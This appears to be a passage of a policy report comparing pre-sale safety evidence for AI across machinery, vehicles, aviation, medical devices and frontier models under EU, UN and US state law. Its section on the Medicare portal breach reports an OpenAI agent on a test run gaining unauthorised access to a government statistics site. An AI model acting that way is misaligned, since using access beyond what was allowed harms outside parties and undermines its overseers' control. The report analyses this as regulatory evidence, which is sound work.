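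The AI Act's duties for products were originally due on 2 August 2027, and the omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for all products in the annex. If machinery had stayed in Section A, its makers would still have had until then, so the dates don't support the claim that the move itself opens a gap before August 2028. If workers lost a year of protection, the postponement was the cause.

The Machinery Regulation already contains some rules for AI, and it will apply on its own for just over 18 months before the new requirements are due. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the company must keep that data for a year. Only authorities that make a reasoned request can obtain the data, so the forklift driver and the safety representative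 would have no right to see it. If a frozen network isn't self-evolving, the duty to record may not apply.

Ståhl and Romani are right that the regulation lacks other duties. It does not require checks on whether the training data included enough people in wheelchairs or dark clothing, and it has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules on monitoring AI after sale. Notified bodies might well ask about training data, but their questions could differ.

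For the forklift, the meaning of "self-evolving" probably matters more than the move. A product's AI is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, and the new requirements for machinery will cover only high-risk AI. On the broad reading, the braking system will need an outside assessment from January 2027 and will have to meet the new requirements later. On the narrow reading, a frozen system built in by the forklift's maker needs no outside assessment, so it would not have been high-risk under the AI Act either, and the protection that the unions fear losing would never have covered it.

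The larger risk comes after August 2028, because if the Commission misses its deadline, no part of the AI Act automatically applies instead. The Commission could also write the requirements loosely, and EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts. The list of provisions the Commission must reflect also leaves out the AI Act's fines, which for most breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of the Machinery Regulation.

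Ståhl and Romani also worry that narrowing the definition of a safety component further could exclude AI-supported braking. The omnibus has already revised the definition, and its preamble excludes AI intended only for user assistance, convenience or better performance. A company might try to describe automatic braking as driver assistance, but that shouldn't succeed under the present text, since the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety.

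### Lobbying and late standards

Ståhl and Romani attribute the move to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, some of it public. CECE, which represents construction equipment makers, reported that it was supporting the European Parliament's position on the omnibus (CECE (2026)), which sought to align the AI Act's high-risk requirements with those of the Machinery Regulation. The industry got much of what it wanted on this point.

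Industry lobbying was less successful elsewhere. The omnibus did not delay the outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems. In January, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions until the Cyber Resilience Act applied. In April, the Commission told its expert group that it did not foresee a delay.

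Standards for AI safety features in machinery are late. The European Commission requested them in January 2025 and wanted the most urgent standards, whatever their subject, within a year. At the Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), held that April, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He thought this might be because few machines seemed to use AI for safety. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that there were still no harmonised machinery standards on AI.

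The AI Act has its first standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard, which covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine safety software. Until machinery has its own AI standards, machine builders may use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements. But EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, not how often a detector may miss a person. It also isn't specific to any kind of machine, so for both reasons it can't by itself exempt the maker of a Part B product from an outside assessment.

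The EU postponed the AI Act's duties, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The Machinery Regulation's duties still start on time, and more products must go to notified bodies for outside assessment because standards are missing. In 2025, an industry representative asked whether companies could skip this assessment if the standards were late, and the Commission replied that the law did not allow it.

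This could end like the American press rule, under which nobody would validate the light curtains. ETUC expects it to work better, because national authorities can accredit notified bodies for AI without harmonised standards, by checking their procedures, their staff's competence and their assessments of test models. The machinery bodies had also set up a working group on AI by April 2025. European notified bodies don't have to rule out every dangerous single failure, which the American rule would have required of validators. But there may be too few qualified assessors at first, and any delay will cost companies money.

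### Automated cars: the same evidence, required or optional

In June 2026, the UN body that writes international vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while active. The maker of such a system must present a safety case, let auditors examine its safety management, and report on how the cars perform after sale. The audit covers how the company finds hazards, controls software changes and learns from incidents. A 2020 UN regulation covered only systems that keep a car in its lane.

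These requirements suit a product whose safety would take millions of hours of test driving to prove. An authority can examine the company's argument and methods first, then check both against what happens on the road. Applying ISO/PAS 8800, the carmakers' specification for machine learning, can provide some of the evidence.

Under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Britain and Japan, a country that applies a UN regulation accepts approvals that other members grant under it. A new regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months. The United States does not belong to this agreement, largely because type approval does not fit with American self-certification, and so has no vote on its regulations. But it belongs to a 1998 agreement under which members set global technical regulations by consensus. A member that votes for one must put it through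 its own rule-making process but may still decide not to adopt it.

The United States moved in the other direction that same month. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Under the proposal, made in January 2025, independent assessors would have reviewed participating companies' safety cases and safety management, and the companies would have given NHTSA data on how their vehicles performed. The UN rules require much the same kind of evidence.

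The withdrawal changed little on the road, since the programme had never started and a careless company could have opted out. But it left the federal government without a regular process in which an outsider reads an automated car's safety case before the car carries passengers. NHTSA can still order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Some states, such as California, require permits.

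The US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never did. A House subcommittee approved a new version in February 2026. It would require companies to prepare a safety case, and would greatly raise the limit on how many vehicles each company may sell under an exemption from the federal standards, now 2,500 a year. Exemptions matter because some of those standards assume that a car has a driver, a steering wheel and pedals.

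### Aircraft: the network must stand still

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers only models trained in advance and frozen at the time of approval. A new version is a design change that the manufacturer must get approved. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first formal guidance for meeting future rules on AI.

EASA groups AI by how much it leaves to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, for example by pointing out a runway. At Level 2 the AI and the person work as a team, and at Level 3 the AI acts with little or no human supervision. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, so the agency has started with uses in which a pilot or controller could catch a mistake, although the 737 MAX shows that safety can depend heavily on an untested assumption about how pilots will respond.

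In its 2024 AI roadmap, America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps and gain experience with lower-risk uses first. Learning AI is a particular problem for aviation because approval applies to one defined design, and an aircraft whose software had since changed would no longer match it.

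The AI Act leaves this system in place. The omnibus amends seven articles of the EU's aviation law to require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. The preamble to the omnibus says this must not interfere with the existing authorities and procedures.

### Medical devices: approving the change in advance

A hospital might use a neural network to look for bleeding in brain scans. When the hospital buys a new scanner, the images may look slightly different and the network may miss more cases. Leaving the network unchanged could then be more dangerous than retraining it.

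The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company retrain a device's neural network without applying again if the changes fall within a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The agency's final guidance, from December 2024, allows plans to include both automatic updates and updates made by the company's staff.

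The plan works partly because a company can test a retrained network quickly. If the network should find about 95 percent of bleeds, and the company wants to know the true rate to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the number of scans it needs from patients with a bleed is:

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

A large hospital group could collect test scans in advance and reuse them, though a company that tuned each version of its network to the same scans would learn less from each test. An aircraft maker can't use this kind of test to check for a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The comparison has limits, because the result of a scan test holds only for similar scans, and the network may do worse in a hospital with different patients.

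Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not require a new assessment if the company defined them in advance and included them in the original assessment. Notified bodies for medical devices have been more cautious. They generally regard devices that keep learning in the field as impossible to certify unless the maker keeps them within the limits it has validated.

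Medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act's duties will apply to them directly from 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where those duties can be limited because existing product law protects people equally well. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies for medical devices may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions. They can apply for designation under the AI Act at any time.

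Under the transition rules, a company that sells one unit of an AI system before the duties begin can keep selling that type indefinitely without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason not to retrain an old network, even when retraining would help patients.

### Which explanations fit

| Product | Who checks the AI before sale? | What if the network changes later? |
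|---|---|---|
| Factory machine, EU | A notified body if the system is "self-evolving"; otherwise this depends on the product and the standards | The maker must reassess it, and tell the notified body, if there is one, about changes that could affect conformity |
| Automated car, UN rules | An approval authority | Changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| Automated car, US | The maker | The maker decides, and must fix safety defects |
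| Aircraft | An aviation authority | The maker needs approval for the new version |
| Medical device, US | The FDA, for most devices that need a review | The maker may retrain within an approved plan |

The UN and American rules for cars offer the clearest comparison, because the cars, the possible injuries and the difficulty of measuring safety are the same under both. Severity, human backup and measurability therefore can't explain why the rules differ. Liability might, since American makers face a stronger threat of lawsuits, but both systems also check AI the way they already checked brakes and steering. Aviation authorities likewise apply to AI their existing practice of approving each design change. Most of these rules extend an existing way of checking products to AI, so the forces that shaped those systems decades ago still influence them.

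Ease of testing and human backup better explain how regulators treat a neural network that changes. A company can test a retrained brain-scan network on a few hundred images, and a doctor usually reads the scan too. There is no such quick test for aircraft, and Europe's aviation guidance starts with uses that keep a person involved.

EU lawmakers required outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems in machinery because they did not trust the technology. Accidents explain little about the requirement, since few machines used AI for safety at the time. Whether people chose a risk is also a poor guide to how much proof regulators require. Pedestrians did not choose to share the road with driverless cars, yet the United States does not require federal approval of those cars in advance.

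The machinery case gives some support to the idea that companies influence the rules. The industry wanted a single set of rules and largely got it, though it did not get a delay to the outside assessments. The explanation based on cost also fits this result. Stigler's theory predicts rules that keep out new competitors, but the move to the Machinery Regulation doesn't obviously do that, because small and new companies also save the cost of a second assessment.

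## What general-purpose AI models must show, and who demands it

A forklift maker knows that its network has to detect people. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't describe its job as precisely. One customer uses the model to write emails, another to check drug doses, and a third lets it operate a computer unsupervised. The new laws on general-purpose models start mainly from how much computing power the developer used to train them, while most product laws start from what a product is for.

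California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its main duties until 2028. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's AI Act has set duties for all general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

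| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must a large developer show? | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit | That it has tested the model and reduced systemic risks |
| Who checks? | State officials, with no routine audit | A new state office and the attorney general | An auditor the developer hires | The European Commission's AI Office |
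| When? | The report is due by release | The report is due by release | The report is due by release; plans and audits start in 2028 | Mostly from release onwards |
| What if proof is missing? | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires an authority to approve a model before release. In that respect they resemble the American system for cars, but there are no federal performance standards for AI models as there are for cars.

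### Publishing a plan and proving safety

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects that a developer's plan must cover. They include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets the developer decide what the plan says on each subject. It also limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. That definition does not cover a chatbot recommending a fatal dose to one patient.

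The developer must follow its own plan and must not make materially false statements about it. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that could help a novice make nerve gas, and another promises only to consider extra safeguards for such a model. If both release one without safeguards, the first has broken the law, but the second may not have, provided it considered adding them. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Publicity partly offsets this, because customers and rivals can see when a plan is weak, and a developer that materially changes its plan must publish its reasons within 30 days.

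The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) imposes nearly identical duties. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires only names, addresses, owners and contact details, so registration provides no evidence of safety.

The New York office that receives these registrations can write further rules, such as additional reporting and publication requirements (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The governor believes the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), though a power over reporting may not cover them. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New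 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting risk management to showing that it works as intended. That description seems right for the developer's processes, but the auditor still largely judges the developer against its own plan. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

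The EU comes closest to demanding a level of safety. Developers of models with systemic risk must run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves, and to send the AI Office a report explaining why. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

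The EU's penalties are also much larger than New York's. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $1.1 million an hour, which is more than New York's highest fine for a first violation. An EU fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would cost the same developer $300 million.

### Why integrity levels don't fit

The builder of the welding cell could say who might get hurt, how often they came near the arm and whether they could step back. A model developer can't answer these questions for uses that customers haven't thought of yet.

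If the developer of a language model tried to grade its known uses separately, answering recipe questions would need no integrity level and operating a crane would need a high one. But the model uses the same weights for both, so the developer could hardly show that the two functions are independent. Under IEC 61508, the whole model would then need the level required for operating the crane.

There is also no agreed limit on how often a model may fail, or even an agreed definition of failure. If a model refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, some people will count that as an error and others as a sensible precaution. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million would fail 1,000 times a day, which might be trivial or intolerable depending on the failures.

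Test results can also depend on how a question is formatted, so a model could pass with one version and fail with another. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor formatting changes.

The failure rates in machinery standards describe parts that fail by chance, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep rephrasing the request until the model answers. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate measured on ordinary users would therefore be little help in predicting whether deliberate misuse would succeed.

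Developers also update their models often, and a significant update can make earlier tests unreliable, as it does for driverless cars. Falling back to a safe state is harder too. A chatbot can often refuse to answer, but refusing isn't safe if the user is describing a medical emergency. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may have to stop halfway through moving a hospital's records. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep running copies that the developer can't switch off.

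The finished product is easier to grade because its maker knows what it will be used for. But a language model, unlike the welding cell's scanner, comes without a stated failure rate. The product's maker gets test scores and a description of safeguards, and has to work out for itself how often the model will fail at that task.

### Certifying by sampling

Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose that an authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and define the inputs it applies to. The developer would then test whether the model meets that limit. This would separate the political decision about how much risk to accept from the engineering work, and the limit would be public before testing began.

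Their main example is a camera network that detects pedestrians, and the test uses two existing methods, called RoMA and gRoMA.

1. The tester picks an image that the network classifies correctly, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise.
2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence the network assigns to any wrong answer.
3. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it tries a mathematical transformation to make them fit.
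4. From the fitted curve, it estimates how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold.
5. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The tester doesn't need access to the network's weights, so an outside assessor could repeat the test. In an earlier study of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 percent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy helped develop both methods, so the proposal partly promotes the authors' own tools.

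The method's guarantee requires the scores to follow a bell curve. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often did not, even after the transformation. The estimates of 94.44 and 93.94 percent were still close to the true values of 94.61 and 93.84, but the formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the inputs to a range where the scores do fit the curve. The certificate could then fail to cover the typing errors that real users make.

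The sample sizes are an even bigger obstacle. For the braking example, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For a margin m and 99 percent confidence, the number of images is about:

n = ln(100) ÷ (2m²)

With m at one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, and the test would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Simply counting failures would take far fewer trials, since about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure would support the same claim. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but they don't report this calculation or any measured results for the braking system. Their limit is also per hour of driving, while the method estimates a probability per altered image.

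The method is practical for modest claims, since a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images. It could therefore help certify a narrow tool with a human backup, but it doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the defined range, which are among the main worries about general-purpose models. Levy and Perl list governing those models as an open problem.

### Grading the audit instead of the model

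Brundage and colleagues instead propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more internal information and examine the company as a whole, including AI systems that only its own staff use. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers, and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

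The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, security and wider social harms such as addiction. Because models change so often, a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A separate body would supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

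These grades describe how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, whereas integrity levels describe how dependable the product is. A level 4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous. The proposal therefore still needs standards for what counts as safe, and auditors would have to rely on the company's own policies, the law and industry practice. Some contributors work for organisations that promote or sell such assessments, including UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, although according to the paper not every contributor endorses every claim.

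Illinois has adopted the idea of an outside audit, but without grades like these. Two auditors could both report substantial compliance after doing very different amounts of work, and a reader would have to compare their methods to notice the difference.

### Courts and chatbots

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to rule that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

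This was an early ruling, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. No jury decided either question, because Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. Character Technologies had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide in August 2025. OpenAI, which has denied responsibility for his death, introduced parental controls the next month.

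Chatbot cases have one advantage over the Toyota case because the conversations survive and a family's lawyers can read them message by message. The lawyers may still struggle to prove that the chatbot caused a suicide, which can have many causes.

The lawsuits have pressured companies to change their products, but they haven't created a duty to prove safety before release. They did help the case for a California law, supported by Garcia, that requires companies offering companion chatbots to maintain and publish a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The law also lets injured users sue, a right that New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier models expressly do not create.

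The EU's new product liability directive makes injury claims easier to prove, but lawmakers could also weaken the threat of liability. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly if they met certain conditions, including publishing a safety protocol. Publishing a protocol would then help developers defend themselves in court, even if the protocol was poor.

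### Insurers and buyers

Unlike boiler insurers, AI insurers have few records of past losses so far. They also risk many claims at once, because a faulty update to one model could harm a thousand policyholders simultaneously, whereas large numbers of boilers rarely explode on the same day.

Many insurers have responded by trying to avoid the risk. In 2025 several, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Insurers that exclude these claims don't require developers to show anything. The loss stays with the customer or the developer, who may or may not take more care as a result.

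A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than promised. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard. Companies must produce evidence to get this insurance, so the arrangement resembles boiler insurance on a small scale. But it mostly affects companies that sell tools built on general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which exclusions insurers may use, and to require frontier developers that win public contracts to carry explicit AI coverage.

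Customers usually have less power over AI developers than carmakers have over their suppliers, because there are few leading developers and millions of customers. OpenAI's standard consumer terms offer its services "as is" and cap its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is more. Large business customers negotiate better terms and often ask for security reports or certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. This certification doesn't show how often a model fails.

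Governments buy enough to demand more documentation from AI developers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's tests and intended uses. The instructions mainly concerned truthfulness and political neutrality. A powerful buyer may also want fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

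Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of purchase, especially in health and defence. Until governments do, buyers mostly get documents that developers already produce.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was on a test run about public spending on medicines. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed combined health statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had reached personal details. OpenAI revealed the breach to the public only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*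 (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays and worries within the Australian government.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to Australian MPs and described new internal safeguards, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory incident reporting, although the article that quotes it, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), has a headline saying that Australia will require incident reports. Another recommendation concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown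 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The breach had a quick political effect, but so far it has changed OpenAI's statements and Australia's plans more than what any developer must show. New laws could start in 2027.

The American state laws might not have required a report of this incident even if it had happened in California. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one that involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the Medicare breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that the law defines as reportable.

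Approval before sale might not have helped either, because the agent breached the statistics portal during a test. Unlike a factory press, an AI agent with internet access can harm people outside the company before it is finished. This supports Brundage and colleagues' argument that audits should cover a company's internal use of AI. The three state laws address internal use partly by requiring regular summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments, but those summaries need not mention a breach like this one.

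Incidents also came up in the debate over the Illinois audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* quotes the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, who cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. Those examples may have helped persuade lawmakers, but lawmakers in California and New York saw the same news and did not require a yearly audit.

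### Who weakened the New York law?

New York's law became milder as it moved through the legislature and the governor's office. The table compares an early print of the bill (on the New York State Senate website), the law as first signed (in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*), and the final version.

| Version | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly outside audit | Highest fines for first and later violations |
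|---|---|---|---|
| Early bill | Yes | Yes | $10 million, $30 million |
| Law signed in December 2025 | Yes | No | $10 million, $30 million |
| Law as amended in March 2026 | No | No | $1 million, $3 million |

The ban came closer than anything else in these state laws to requiring a level of safety, but the law didn't define "unreasonable" and developers wouldn't have needed approval. The first two versions also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the final transparency section drops this too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which is fair but leaves out the loss of the ban.

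Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. A political group with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. The lobbying and campaigning make industry influence a likely explanation for the weaker provisions, but the governor may also have wanted to match California's rules so that companies faced fewer conflicting duties. The final law isn't weaker in every respect, since it adds the new office and registration.

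Federal attempts to override state AI laws have achieved less. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. When the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote about the Illinois law in July 2026, the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's. The firm thought the Illinois law was more exposed to a challenge because of its audit requirement. In a June 2026 order, the president favored voluntary cooperation with developers.

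Some companies support stricter rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, while trade groups objected to its effects on liability, standards and open-source work. Stigler's theory would explain the companies' support if audits kept out new rivals, but most newcomers would be exempt because the audit applies only above $500 million in revenue. A simpler explanation may be that careful testing puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its large competitors must do it too. Companies may also hope that one state's law will become a national baseline.

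### The case for lighter rules, and for stricter ones

Nobody yet knows which tests predict that a model will cause a catastrophe. If a legislature requires a particular test, developers may spend years improving their scores on something that doesn't measure the real danger. If it requires proof that auditors can't honestly give, it may in effect ban the product, as the American press rule did. Delaying a useful model's arrival in hospitals by a year also does harm, even though nobody can identify the patients it would have helped.

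Overlapping rules also burden developers, who must report the same critical incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Thresholds based on training compute may also become outdated, since an amount that is exceptional today could be ordinary in 2030. California's law reduces this problem by requiring yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions, but lawmakers don't have to act on them.

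As in Shavell's model, the argument for stricter rules is strongest for accidents that a company couldn't pay for. A large developer might survive a $1 billion claim. If its model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, no developer or insurer could pay, and most of the victims would never have used the model. Developers also know far more about their systems than the public does, as the three months between the Medicare breach and its disclosure showed.

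Much of the disagreement is about proof that nobody can produce yet, such as a low failure rate across every possible use. Lawmakers could ask for more evidence without settling that disagreement. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, whether it left out bad results, and whether another team gets similar results from the same procedure. The test-record requirement that New York dropped would have made those checks easier, and it didn't depend on an agreed failure rate.
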